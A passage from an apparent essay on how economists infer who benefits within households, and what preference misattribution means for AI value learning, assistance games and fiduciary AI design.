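With only two months of data, some division always works, because the analyst can suppose that one sister got everything in May and the other got everything in June. Hubner therefore used three periods and three goods. Even then, the test is easy to pass. Of the 605 Dutch couples, 598 passed it, while only 380 of the 463 single people passed the ordinary consistency test. The couples' test is more lenient because an analyst can explain many apparent contradictions by changing the split, so their higher pass rate probably doesn't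 mean that they are more consistent than single people.

Many divisions of the household's spending usually fit the data, so the method gives a range for each person's share instead of a single figure. If the data do not link any good or wage to a particular person, swapping the two members' purchases gives another valid division, so the analyst can't tell which share belongs to which person.

Researchers can narrow the range by applying the method to an estimated demand system, which predicts what households would buy at many prices. Cherchye, Lewbel and colleagues did this in 2015 for childless couples in the United States. Based on household totals, 11 percent of these couples were below the poverty line, while the individual poverty rate was between 15 and 18 percent.

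Another way is to consider what people could expect if they left the marriage. A woman would probably leave if she would be better off alone or with another man who would also gain from the match, so if she stays, her share of household resources must be large enough to make staying at least as good. This approach needs only one observation per household, but it assumes that people can leave. A woman with no savings in a town where divorce is a disgrace may stay even if her share is smaller than the method allows.

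### Inefficient households

All of these methods except Hubner's comparison with single people assume that households are efficient in order to infer who gets what, and they can mislead if that assumption is false. Suppose a heater costs $120 and each sister would get $80 worth of comfort from it. An efficient household would buy it, because together they value it at $160. But if each sister makes her own decisions and hopes the other will pay, neither buys it. An analyst who assumes efficiency will conclude that the heater is worth less than $120 to the two of them together.

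Cherchye and colleagues argue that departures from efficiency are usually modest. They cite a study of farm households in Burkina Faso whose consumption appeared efficient, and their own work with Kenyan data, in which the collective model did better than one where spouses decide separately. But they also cite evidence that people hide income or spending from their partners, in ways related to bargaining power. If a man secretly spends part of his wages on gambling, the survey will miss both that money and the gambling, and the analyst will overestimate his wife's share of the couple's actual resources.

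### Shared goods

A family may spend most of its money on things that several members use. Cherchye and colleagues report that Dutch couples with children in 2009 spent an average of €311 a month on the husband's private goods, €303 on the wife's, €479 on children and €1,828 on other shared goods. Only about a fifth of the total was private to one of the adults. The nearly equal private spending of husbands and wives is therefore weak evidence of whether they benefited equally from the household's money.

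With shared goods, the two-stage result still holds in a modified form. The couple first decides how much to spend on shared goods, then divides what is left. But even if they divide it equally, one can be much better off than the other if the couple spent most of its money on a large garden that only one of them enjoys. To compare their welfare, an analyst also needs to know how much each person values the garden. This is harder to infer than who wears which clothes, because both can use the garden.

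### Buying out of care for another member

People also buy things for each other because they care about each other. This does less damage to the collective model than one might expect. If the woman and her sister have own rewards r₁ and r₂ and concern weights λ₁ and λ₂, an efficient household maximizes

(r₁ + λ₁r₂) + µ(r₂ + λ₂r₁) = (1 + µλ₂)r₁ + (µ + λ₁)r₂

This has the same form as before, but with different weights on the sisters' own rewards. The household still behaves as though it divided the money and let each sister spend her share as she liked, so an analyst can use the same methods to learn about the split and each sister's own tastes.

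The analyst can't learn why the household divides its money as it does. If the woman has all the bargaining power (µ = 0) but cares as much about her sister's reward as her own (λ₁ = 1), they will split the budget equally. Two selfish sisters with equal power would do the same. Cherchye and colleagues point out that this makes it debatable how to judge each person's welfare, since the analyst knows what each member gets but not how much satisfaction she takes in what the other gets.

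The result requires each sister to want the other to be well off by the other's own standards. If one sister thinks tea is bad for the other and buys her less of it, what the other drinks no longer reflects how she would spend her own share. The same happens if one sister does all the shopping and misjudges what the other likes. Clothing can raise a similar problem, because a man who cares how his wife dresses may influence what she buys, and her clothes are then no longer a purely private good.

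### Children who do not choose

Many collective models include only the adults as decision-makers and treat spending on children as a shared good that both parents value. These models can estimate how much the parents value this spending, but not what the children would have chosen.

Dunbar and colleagues instead model children as having their own preferences and their own share of the budget. This lets researchers estimate child poverty, but they infer the children's share from spending on clothes, which parents still mostly buy. If parents buy their daughter better clothes as they get richer because they worry about what the neighbors think, researchers using this method will take the purchases as evidence of her preferences. The estimate of her share may still be roughly right, since she does receive the clothes, but she might have preferred something else, such as a bicycle.

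## What misattributed preferences mean for value learning

If economists mistake parents' worry about the neighbors for their daughter's taste in clothes, they get a statistic wrong. An AI system that inferred its goals from the same purchases would act on the mistake and keep buying her clothes. *Value learning* means giving an AI system goals that it infers from people, usually from their behavior. Designers can instead write the goals down, but they often do this badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

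### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe value learning as a game between a human and a robot, which later papers call an *assistance game*:

1. The human knows θ, which determines how good every outcome is. The robot knows only how likely each possible θ is.
2. At each step, both observe the situation and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, their actions and θ.
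4. The robot sees what the human did and updates its beliefs about θ.

In one example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot can then make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she made what she liked best, she would make two paperclips. The robot would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's, so she has a reason to teach the robot.

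Now suppose she much prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9), but makes two staples because a colleague has run out. A robot that takes the staples as evidence of her taste will estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 more. Those staples are worth 9 to her, compared with 81 for 90 paperclips, and the colleague needed only two. The robot's mistake is much larger than her favor because it can make far more than she can.

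The difficulty is that θ both explains what the human does in the game and defines success for the robot, whose payoff is "exactly the human's actual reward". By definition, the human is also the principal, so the actor, the principal and the beneficiary are one person. Her reward can mathematically depend on other people, for instance on whether her colleague has staples. But θ then describes her effective reward, and the robot will pursue everything that drives her choices, including duty and pay.

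#### Several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. Each person has a private reward function and does some work while the robot watches. The robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. One way to do this, described in an earlier workshop version with the same title, is to apply IRL to each person's behavior separately and add up the results. This assumes that each person's behavior expresses their own reward.

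Fickinger and colleagues worry instead that people may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose a robot watches the two sisters and then makes tea as often as they did, on average. If both behave as they would on their own, it will make tea 58 percent of the time. If the sister who prefers coffee makes only coffee while the robot watches, this falls to 44 percent. A 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that few methods avoid the incentive to exaggerate. Those that do either limit the robot to two courses of action, let one person choose, or pick at random among methods of these two kinds.

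The proposed solution is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. For example, a woman who makes only coffee to influence a robot also has to drink it. If people care enough about the direct results of their work relative to what the robot will do later, honesty is always their best strategy. In a vote with three people and three options, even moderate consequences reduced the share of possible preferences that invite manipulation from a third to a ninth.

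This solution works less well when people work for others. When a carer cooks dinner for a patient, her cooking may accurately reflect her effective reward, but the robot will record the patient's dinner as good for her. If he is bedridden and does no work the robot can observe, the sum includes no reward of his own, and the robot will serve him only as far as her behavior suggests. If he can show the robot what he wants, it will count his dinner twice, once as good for her and once as good for him.

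### Serving the carer instead of the patient

Suppose the carer works in the patient's home. A warm room is better for him by 4 units, while she is more comfortable in a cool one by 1. She gives his comfort the same weight as her own (λ = 1), so on balance she favors a warm room by 3 units and keeps it warm 95 percent of the time. An assistant that learns from her behavior without modeling the patient will conclude that she likes warm rooms.

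On the carer's day off, the assistant will heat her own apartment, where she would choose a cool room 73 percent of the time. It will also turn off the patient's heating when he is home alone and heating costs the equivalent of 3.5 units, because it values warmth at only 3. Warmth is worth 4 to him, but the assistant has subtracted the carer's discomfort even though she isn't there.

A company that tested the assistant only during the carer's shifts would find nothing wrong. The assistant would also learn little about the carer's own needs, because she spends most of the day on the needs of the man she cares for, so it might suggest another shift when she has a free evening.

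### Reading preferences from a room

An AI system may not need to see people act to infer their preferences. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot that finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy room can infer that somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

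Their method assumes that one person, Alice, has been acting in the room for a certain number of steps and follows the Boltzmann rule. For each reward function she might have, it considers all the ways she could have behaved and adds up the probabilities of those that would leave the room as the robot found it. It then looks for the reward function that makes this total as large as possible. The robot pursues a weighted sum of this reward and its explicit instructions. Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds:

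| What the robot found | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase on the way to the door | Breaking vases is bad | Walked around it |
| Two apples in a basket near some trees | Alice wants apples picked | Picked apples |
| A running toy train and one missing battery | Alice wants the train to run and doesn't want batteries | Put the other battery in the train |
| An intact vase far from Alice's usual route | Almost nothing | Broke it |

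In the last test, the robot knew where Alice had started, and she would have had no reason to go near the vase. When the robot was unsure where she had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and avoided breaking the vase.

The battery test shows that the method can mistake a means for an end. Alice used up a battery to keep the train running, and the robot inferred, in part, that she wanted to get rid of batteries.

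Alice both arranges the room and gives the robot its instructions, but in many homes different people do these two things. Suppose the owner likes her books arranged by height and pays a cleaner to keep them that way. If the robot treats the cleaner as Alice because she moves the books, it will attribute the owner's preference to her. If the cleaner later used the same robot at home, it might rearrange her own books by height. If the robot treats the owner as Alice, it will be right about the books but may attribute the cleaner's habits to the owner, such as keeping the mop behind the kitchen door.

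The robot can also make an error by assuming that Alice has been at work longer than she has. Shah and colleagues found that it then underestimates how much she wants things done. If it sees two picked apples and assumes she had 100 steps to pick them, it infers that she didn't want apples very much. Similarly, if an owner pays someone to clean for three hours, a robot that thinks she did the cleaning herself, with all week to do it, might conclude that she hardly minds dust.

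*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more complex simulated robots, which could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it. The extended method still relies on the assumption that the situation already reflects what people want.

Shah and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A robot could model a room as the work of several people who have different tasks but agree about what to leave alone. This works for the vase because neither the owner nor the cleaner wants it broken. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that the robot could then follow its instructions, respect the shared preferences and ignore other people's tasks. The cleaner's tasks would no longer be a problem, but people can also disagree about what to leave alone. For example, a patient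 may want the window shut while his carer wants it open.

The method also cannot detect wishes that nobody has acted on. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there. The same problem arises with a bedridden patient at home, because other people arranged nearly everything in his room. If nobody noticed that he wanted his chair by the window, the room contains no evidence of it.

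### Counting some people twice

Even a system that learned everyone's effective reward perfectly could go wrong when adding them up. Suppose it has to choose between two outcomes for a parent and child:

| | Outcome X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's own reward | 5 | 0 |
| Child's own reward | 0 | 4 |
| **Sum of own rewards** | **5** | **4** |
| Parent's effective reward (λ = 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Child's effective reward (λ = 0) | 0 | 4 |
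| **Sum of effective rewards** | **5** | **8** |

X wins by 5 to 4 if the system adds up own rewards, but Y wins by 8 to 5 if it adds up effective rewards. The effective total counts the child's 4 units twice, once for the child and once through the parent's concern. The parent, who gives the child's reward the same weight as her own, would still choose X.

In general, if λᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's own reward, the sum of effective rewards gives person j a total weight of

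1 + (sum of λᵢⱼ over everyone else)

A child with two parents and four grandparents who all have λ = 1 toward her therefore counts seven times, while an orphan counts once. If two neighbors each have λ = −1 toward a man whom nobody else cares about, his total weight is −1, and the system will act to make him worse off. The distortion disappears if everyone receives the same total concern, because all the weights are then equal.

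#### Dworkin, Harsanyi and their critics

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a fair sum of people's preferences should exclude *external* preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, adding up preferences is attractive because it treats everyone's wishes equally. But if external preferences count, people's chances depend partly on how much others like or respect them, which Dworkin called "a form of double counting". He was mainly concerned with prejudice, such as a white applicant's support for a law school that excludes Black people, but he also wanted to exclude affection, since it too favors some people over others.

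John Harsanyi, an economist who developed a well-known argument for adding up utilities, seems to have taken more than one position on which preferences to exclude. According to Chang, he excluded moral preferences but kept personal ones, which included concern for family and friends. Ng (1999) reports in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that in a 1995 article Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

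Critics reply that ignoring people's concern for others is unequal treatment too. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called it "undercounting", and the legal scholar Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, because counting a parent's concern is only a mistake if it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument. Chang nevertheless adopts Dworkin's distinction, partly because of cases in which a majority hates a minority. R.M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher, was willing to count even a Nazi's desires and thought that the victims' suffering would outweigh them in any real case. But Chang points out that, however weak each Nazi's hatred, enough Nazis would outweigh the victims' suffering.

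Many economists would also count concern for others. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who reviewed experiments on altruism and dislike of inequality. They concluded that if people have such preferences, it makes little sense to choose policies as though everyone cared only about their own consumption.

Their view is stronger if λ = 2 in the parent and child example. The parent's effective reward is then 5 under X and 8 under Y, so both the parent and the child prefer Y. A system that adds up own rewards would still choose X, which violates the Pareto principle that Y should be chosen over X if everyone prefers it. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, notes that many people find the principle less compelling when preferences concern others. But it would be odd for an assistant to overrule both parent and child to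 protect the parent's own reward when she would willingly give it up for the child.

#### Feeling and concern

Ng proposes a compromise. If a mother is happy because her child is happy, Ng calls this *minding* and counts her happiness as part of her own welfare. If she would help the child even if doing so made her less happy overall, Ng calls the extra motive *concerning* and does not count it, because the sum of welfare already includes the child's. The distinction resembles Sen's between sympathy and commitment.

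To show that minding should count, Ng imagines a lottery that decides which of two people will die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Her relatives' suffering is additional to her own loss, so including both is not double counting.

Another thought experiment is meant to show that people care about more than their own feelings. You have two seconds to press one of two buttons. One gives you a slightly happier life but sends everyone else to hell, and the other gives everyone else a good life. You will forget the choice immediately, so guilt cannot affect your happiness. Most people would still choose the good life for everyone else.

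In practice, behavior does not distinguish the two motives, so an analyst who had correctly estimated λ would still not know how much of it to exclude.

Mori allows concern for others to affect the result only by setting how much each person's own preferences count. A mother's concern could increase the weight given to her daughter's preferences, but it could not replace the daughter's wish for a bicycle with the mother's wish that she dress well. This rule protects people from having others decide what is good for them. It does not settle whether X or Y should win, because adding up effective rewards in the example also amounts to giving the child's own reward a weight of 2.

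Designers who add up the rewards that IRL infers have taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing. If they estimate each person's own rewards separately from that person's concern for others, they can at least choose which to count. The dispute matters less for an assistant that serves only the parent, because the child then counts only once, through the parent's concern.

### Four replies

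One reply, largely right for a carer at work, is that concern for others is a real preference, so an assistant should help people act on it. The carer wants her patient to be warm, and an assistant that ignored this because the warmth isn't for her would be useless. But effective reward also includes duty and pay, and helping someone do more of what she does out of duty may not be a kindness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses models in which one person's utility depends on another's, and considers them only a partial solution. Such models can represent a daughter's concern for her father, but not whether it comes from affection or from oppressive expectations of daughters.

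Another reply is to add the beneficiary to the description of the situation. A single reward function can then assign a warm room 3 when the carer is with the patient and −1 when she is alone. The assistance game allows this, and the assistant would no longer overheat her apartment. Leaving the beneficiary out can do lasting damage. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a robot whose model omits things a person cares about may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

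However, the system has to learn or be told who the beneficiary is, and it needs enough examples for each one. A value of 3 for a warm room also still combines the patient's comfort, the carer's discomfort and how much she cares about him. To recover what the room is worth to him, the system would need evidence that separates the carer's own taste from her concern for him.

Language models could supply many of the missing labels. If the carer writes that "he was shivering again last night", a language model can identify whom the heating is for, even though no sensor records it. It can also use general knowledge, such as that a woman of 30 who buys a walking frame is probably buying it for someone else. Newer models are likely to do this better than those that applied parents' tastes to their children in tests of assistant memory. But no model can extract from text a purpose that nobody mentioned,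 and general knowledge about old people can turn into a stereotype. Knowing that a purchase is for the patient also doesn't establish that he wants it.

Finally, the system could ask. Hadfield-Menell shows that a system has a reason to seek supervision when it is uncertain about what people want. Suppose the carer tells an assistant to order soup. The patient needs the low-salt kind, but the carer prefers the ordinary kind. Ordering the wrong soup would mean a loss of 4 units, and the annoyance of a question would mean a loss of 0.5. If the assistant thinks it 70 percent likely that the soup is for the patient, ordering low-salt soup without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. That is more than 0.5, so the assistant should ask.

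An assistant whose model includes only the carer would not ask whom the soup is for, because its model gives it no reason to be uncertain. As with the coffee and tea, more data would only make it more confident. Asking therefore depends on the second reply, because the system can't ask about another beneficiary until it considers that there may be one.

The system also has to ask the right person. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have a robot ask Alice what to do when its instructions conflict with what it infers from the room. The cleaner can explain that she arranges the books for the owner, but only the owner knows whether she still likes them that way. A carer can say that the soup is for the patient, but if the patient can no longer speak for himself, her account of his wishes is a guess. When several people share a system, they may have reasons to exaggerate in their answers, as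 they do in their behavior.

People also cannot always correct the system by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell studied a setting in which people act only to send messages to a robot. This can work very well, but it can fail badly if the robot interprets the messages differently from how people mean them. For example, a carer might show a robot how to make a patient's porridge to teach it what the patient likes. If the robot treats every demonstration as evidence of the demonstrator's own preferences, a clearer demonstration will make it more certain that the carer likes porridge.

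### Changing what the system aims for

Some researchers think that the goal itself needs to change, and that systems should not simply maximize a reward inferred from behavior.

#### Modeling why people value things

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, wants AI systems to learn why people value things. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an ordinary IRL system may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact, she values it because she doesn't want the flu. Under the proposal, the value of an outcome o is

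V(o) = r(o) + (the difference o makes to the expected value of other outcomes)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 5 percent. If she doesn't value the vaccine for its own sake, its value is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. A system that knows this can predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she became immune. It can also predict her attitude to things she has never encountered. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, without ever having seen him run from one.

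De Font-Reaulx does not discuss acting for others, but the formula applies to the carer. A warm room is worth −1 to her for its own sake, and its effect on the patient's comfort is worth 4, for a total of 3. When the patient is away, the room has no such effect and its value to her falls to −1. The system gets both cases right, and because it represents his comfort separately, it can detect if something other than heating would serve him better.

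Her behavior alone may not reveal this structure, though, since the total could also be 3 if she kept the room warm only because her employer required it. The model also describes her beliefs about him, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar question about a man who smokes because he falsely believes that it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him get cigarettes. The case for not acting on false beliefs is stronger when a carer holds them about a patient, because the patient bears the consequences. The proposal is still a formula and would need tests on real behavior.

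#### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. A general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, which is not the same as satisfying its user's preferences. A good assistant does not assume that a preference from one context applies in another, and it respects the values of people other than its user. It would therefore not infer what the carer likes at home from what she does at work, and it would respect the patient's own values rather than treat the patient as one of her interests.

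They also distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern a person's own good, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which include moral and social considerations. People may express neither when a system asks them to choose. Raters who compare AI answers, for example, usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think training on such comparisons already teaches systems the norms of a role, even though researchers describe it as learning preferences.

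A norm can require an assistant to consider the patient's wishes without specifying what they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants still have to learn the preferences of the people they help, so the inference problem remains, although the norm limits the damage from a wrong inference. People also have to agree on the norms. A care agency might want an assistant that keeps visits short, while patients might want one that lets the carer stay and talk. The agency's preference may prevail if it pays for the assistant.

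#### Fiduciary duties

The law requires a *fiduciary*, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, to be loyal to the people they act for and to take proper care. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), a designer first identifies the context in which the system will operate and whose interests it must serve, and only then assesses those interests. If the system serves several people, the designer must also decide how to combine their interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and meet the standards of care for that context.

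This order suits the carer's case because it settles who the beneficiary is before anyone interprets behavior. Loyalty also limits the influence of whoever pays. An assistant with fiduciary duties to the patient could not reduce his heating to save the agency money, even if the carer's behavior under the agency's rules suggested he could do without it.

The law gives less guidance when beneficiaries disagree. A trustee has a duty of impartiality, but Benthall and Shekman explain that this only requires keeping self-interest and favoritism out of how the trustee balances people's interests, not treating everyone equally. A fiduciary system could therefore choose either X or Y for the parent and child, as long as it had a proper reason. How these duties apply to AI is also legally unsettled.

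The three proposals can lead to different advice. Suppose the patient wants ordinary soup, his doctor recommends the low-salt kind, and the carer buys low-salt soup because her agency tells her to. A system that models the carer's reasons will learn that she is following a rule, and can help her follow it. A system that follows the norms of a good assistant would probably explain the risk to the patient and respect his decision. A fiduciary system has to serve the patient's best interests, which may favor low-salt soup, but the duty of informed consent in health care also gives him a say. All three systems would have to learn from the patient himself how much he would enjoy the salt.
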